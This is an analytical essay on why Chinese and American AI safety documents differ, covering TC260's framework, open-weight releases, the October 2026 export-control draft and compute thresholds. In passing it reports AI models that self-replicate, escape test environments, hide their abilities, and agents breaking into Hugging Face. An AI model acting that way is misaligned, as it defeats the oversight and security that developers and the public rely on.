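In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (April 2024), Rebecca Arcesati and Rogier Creemers trace much of China's approach to AI to the control of online information. Arcesati points to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2021 guidelines on algorithms, which began a long effort to bring companies' algorithms under control. Creemers, of Leiden University, adds that China's leaders have worried about influences on public opinion since at least 1989.

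A regulator with this history would probably look first at the content a new system shows the public and reuse its existing tools. The binding rules fit that prediction well. Matt Sheehan says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. This history also explains the treatment of persuasion better than any other account. Officials already controlled influence over public opinion by regulating the services that carry it, so they had little reason to create a separate category for persuasive models.

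The inherited system does not explain the recent additions well. TC260 worked under the CAC's guidance throughout, and censors had no obvious need for an entry on self-improving AI. But the system may determine how China deals with a new danger once officials decide to act. Sheehan argues that China's filing and testing system could take on AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country's could, whereas the US government spent April to July 2026 working out who was in charge.

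### Capability lag

Another explanation is that a country takes a danger seriously once its own models come close to posing it. Lawfare uses this reasoning to predict that Chinese regulators will restrict very capable open models after people use them for hacking that embarrasses the Communist Party.

The clearest case is the United States, where the Trump administration had promised to regulate AI lightly but changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The policy analyst Dean Ball called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime".

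The Chinese dates fit less well.

| Danger | When TC260 first mentioned it | Test results suggesting that models could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Feb 2024 | Dec 2024, Fudan University, on models from Meta and Alibaba |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Feb 2024 | July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could not rule it out for most models |
| Writing malware | Feb 2024 | Nov 2025, CAICT, on 15 Chinese coding models |
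| Persuasion as a model's ability | Not listed | July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, where most models crossed the warning line |

TC260 mentioned three of these dangers before the tests and still has no entry for the fourth. Even earlier, in July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion while models were becoming more persuasive also contradicts the prediction.

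Model capability seems to affect how much space documents give a danger more than whether they mention it. Malware went from a passing warning in February 2024 to the preface of version 3.0, which came out two months after Kimi K3 took over a simulated network. In an August 2026 headline, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

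However, American models could also have caused this change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and China's state security minister wrote about Mythos, an American model, rather than the Chinese model Kimi. Officials may respond to the most capable model anywhere. If so, the lag between the two countries' models matters less than this explanation implies.

### Development first

China's State Council published its AI+ Plan on 28 August 2025. The plan aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* found a single item on safety risks, at the end of the plan. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who wants a "safety valve" for halting extreme-risk systems, helped draft the plan. He said in September 2025 that the drafters had agreed throughout that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk".

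Zhou proposed the safety valve in a later essay, where, according to AI Safety in China, he also rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it afterwards. The two positions are compatible. His first remark reported what the drafters of an economic plan had agreed, while the essay gave his own view, and a power to suspend a few extreme systems would leave most of the industry alone. But the first remark is poor evidence that Chinese experts dismiss catastrophic risk.

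If officials put development first, they would likely name dangers freely, because naming a danger does not burden companies, and avoid imposing duties that slow companies down. The Framework roughly fits this pattern. In version 3.0, TC260 gives development and security equal weight but calls promoting innovation the "first task", as it did in version 1.0. Because that priority stayed the same while the list of dangers grew, it can explain why the Framework lacks such duties but not why TC260 added new dangers.

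China has also put other goals before AI development. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for three to six months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules on generative AI. The government accepted that delay largely to control content. It has not yet imposed a similar delay to address risks from weapons or loss of control.

Just Security argues that the American and Chinese governments now both treat AI safety as a legitimate but secondary concern, after Washington downgraded it and Beijing slowly said more about it. Deregulation explains part of the American change, since revoking Biden's order freed companies from reporting their safety tests. It does not explain the cuts the White House wanted in NIST's framework, which was voluntary. The administration removed subjects it disliked politically and kept those it regarded as national security.

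### The dispute over open weights

Many Western safeguards depend on the developer running its model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faults. A developer can't do these things with a copy that someone has downloaded, so Chinese developers who release their weights have less use for a framework built on such safeguards.

Chinese companies have several reasons to release their model weights openly. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) begins with two shocks in late 2022. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model, and an open release brings attention from investors and researchers. Laboratory leaders told one of the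 Asia Society contributors that the choice was commercial and that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

If the open release of model weights explained the differences, Chinese documents would favour safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded, and a few do. TC260 recommended leaving weapons data out of training in version 2.0 of its framework, and DeepSeek now promises to test its stronger models without their safeguards before publishing the weights. But TC260 also warned in version 2.0 that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only remedy it offered was better assessment of the flaws that pass from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

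A company can release model weights and still set thresholds. Meta published its thresholds in February 2025, while it was still releasing weights. Developers that release weights need thresholds more than those that don't, because they cannot recall a model after release.

The case against open release is that it can't be reversed. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, argues that nobody can contain a model after release, so developers should release one openly only when they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks down. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that one DeepSeek model never refused to help with hacking or online fraud in CAISI's tests.

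Supporters can cite the same fact in favor of open models. The June restrictions showed foreign users of American models that they could lose access overnight, while no government can take back a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Users can also adapt an open model and keep their data on their own machines. These benefits are real, but they don't protect people from attacks carried out with someone else's copy.

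Both camps include companies with money at stake. Lawfare cites an Axios source who claims that the leading American laboratories or their supporters press the White House every few months to ban open-weight models. Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, where openness has helped them win customers.

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that because Beijing has the power to limit open releases, the absence of limits suggests that officials do not find the security risks serious enough to block them. This test is useful because it relies on conduct instead of documents. But officials might be quite worried and still think the benefits are larger. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source"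 and, in the same speech, warned about the speed of AI's progress.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Comments were due by 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports immediately, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

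Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it had at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranked among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The draft export rules would still allow open release. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain is exempt and that open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly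 and license them overseas. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is showing it can shut off the supply of open models without yet doing so.

The commerce ministry gave safety as its reason for the controls, saying that non-state actors might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure and that it wanted to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) instead classifies the controls on frontier models mainly as intellectual property protection.

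The details support both a commercial and a safety motive. A high rank for usage or training efficiency indicates commercial value much more than danger. But according to Colville, one of the outright bans covers AI that is good at running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. The ability to escape has little commercial value. The exemption for online services fits either motive, because a company that keeps the weights at home protects its secrets and can also cut off abusive users.

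The draft has an obvious gap as a safety measure because it restricts transfers to foreigners, so a Chinese criminal could still use a model that a foreign criminal could not obtain. The draft also bans exports of specified techniques for modifying pathogens, but it lists them among biomedical technologies, separately from AI.

### Borrowed definitions

The figure of 10²⁶ operations also appears in Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53. The commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice, so it very likely took the number from American texts. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as many.

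Borrowing explains some of the wording in Chinese documents. TC260's 2024 entry on weapons reused the wording of Biden's order. But TC260 expanded that entry eight months after Trump revoked the order, so the drafters must have had their own reasons to keep the wording.

They also adapt what they take. The threshold of two trillion parameters has no counterpart in SB 53 or Biden's general reporting rule, and it suits the way Chinese companies build models. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only a small part of the model for each token, or piece of text. A common estimate of training computation is:

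*operations ≈ 6 × parameters active per token × tokens of training text*

A model with two trillion parameters that activates 60 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a seventh of the American threshold. If every parameter were active, training would take 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times the threshold. A regulator who adopted only the American threshold would miss most of China's leading models.

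Chinese drafters adopted the dangers that their own system did not already cover in some other form. Borrowing from Western frameworks does not explain why they left out persuasion, since OpenAI's 2023 framework listed it alongside cyberattack and weapons, and Chinese experts could read the whole document.

### Companies and state bodies

The most detailed American lists come from companies, while the best-known Chinese ones come from state bodies. A company has to decide whether to release a particular model, so it needs a short list with a test for each item. A standards committee writes for every ministry and industry, so its list tends to be broad.

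The type of institution that wrote each document explains a good part of the difference between the countries, because similar institutions in both countries wrote similar documents. NIST's AI 600-1 is broad and sets no thresholds, much like TC260's framework. DeepSeek's policy and the Shanghai framework connect a model's capabilities to decisions about its release, much like American company policies. SB 53 is an exception, since a legislature wrote a list nearly as short as a company's, but California built that law around the frameworks companies already had.

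Institutions also help explain why China's additions appear in guidance before they appear in law. When version 2.0 came out, Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had become cautious about issuing new binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Even so, the CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions.

China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier models. Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society, describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that divide the work of evaluation. Shanghai AI Laboratory has perhaps the strongest technical team, but it builds models itself, and Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to a competitor's model before release. TC260 would find it hard to tie a duty to a threshold if nobody could check when a model had reached it. CAISI cannot demand access either, though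 American companies have agreed to let it test their models.

### Rivalry and the question of sincerity

Each government fears the other's models and suspects the other of talking about safety to gain an advantage. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, wrote in May 2026 that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), he recalled earlier talks in which American experts wanted to discuss safety and their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls.

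Chinese officials and companies have similar doubts about Americans. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". Several Chinese developers told the Asia Society that if Washington really cared about safety, it would allow them more computing power, because laboratories that lack it are more likely to skimp on testing. The developers would benefit from such a change, but testing does use computing power they could otherwise use for training.

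Rivalry explains some entries directly. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a risk of AI, and the American action plan has CAISI look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. Rivalry also gives each side a reason not to slow down. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without one, fear of China can justify putting off restraint however large the American lead is.

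Rivalry with the United States is a poor explanation for the Framework's most technical additions. A government that wanted only to embarrass its rival would gain little from telling its own developers to watch for models that hide their abilities.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the fullest case for Chinese sincerity. It collects statements from leaders and scientists since 2017. In January 2025, for instance, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition over AI to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to want China to be a willing partner. It collected only encouraging statements, so the collection does not show how often officials said something else.

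McGuire's evidence has the opposite weakness. He saw officials negotiate in private, where public image matters less, but this was before Chinese models could carry out attacks and before TC260 wrote most of its material on loss of control. Kendra Schaefer takes a position between the two in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. This would explain why Chinese officials can warn about runaway AI and reject a slowdown in the same month.

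A government's sincerity is easier to judge from decisions that require a sacrifice. The 2023 chatbot delays did, and they showed how much content control mattered to Beijing. A ban on exporting AI that copies itself would require little sacrifice while hardly anyone sells it. It would be much stronger evidence if China ordered a company to withhold a profitable model, at home as well as abroad, because of its capabilities. The same standard applies to Washington. The June restrictions lost Anthropic foreign customers, but they also kept a strategic technology out of foreign hands.

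### Which explanations compete and which combine

Brian Tse of Concordia AI thinks that Chinese and American experts agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly describes a shared but "very general" understanding of the harms. The red lines that scientists from both countries signed fit this view, but the view doesn't explain why the documents differ. Inherited rules and different institutions would explain why experts who agree when they meet write different documents in their own countries.

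Sceptics doubt that the documents reveal priorities at all. They can cite the Asia Society's findings from July 2026 that regulators still focused mainly on political content and that loss of control was largely absent from laboratories' priorities. This is a serious objection to reading the Framework as a ranking, but a weaker one to inferring shifts in priorities from changes to the Framework, because drafters who added a subject must have thought it worth including, even if enforcement stayed the same.

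Several of the explanations apply together. China developed its regulatory machinery to control content and took some of its vocabulary from foreign texts. As models became more capable, officials had a reason to use both, but they were reluctant to impose duties because they wanted rapid development and feared falling behind. For the same two reasons, US officials favoured deregulation until Mythos made the risk of cyberattack hard to ignore.

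Other explanations lead to conflicting predictions. If inheritance is the stronger influence, Chinese regulators will handle a dangerous ability by adding questions to a refusal test, as CAICT did with hazardous chemicals. If capability matters more, they will write rules about what a model can do. The October draft fits the second prediction better, because it defines some of the banned AI by its success rate at cyberattacks.

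Either rivalry or concern about safety could also explain that draft, and licensing decisions could help show which explanation fits better. Refusing a licence for a popular but harmless model would suggest that Beijing mainly wants to protect an industry, while refusing one for an obscure model that is unusually good at breaking into networks would suggest that it is worried about cyberattacks.
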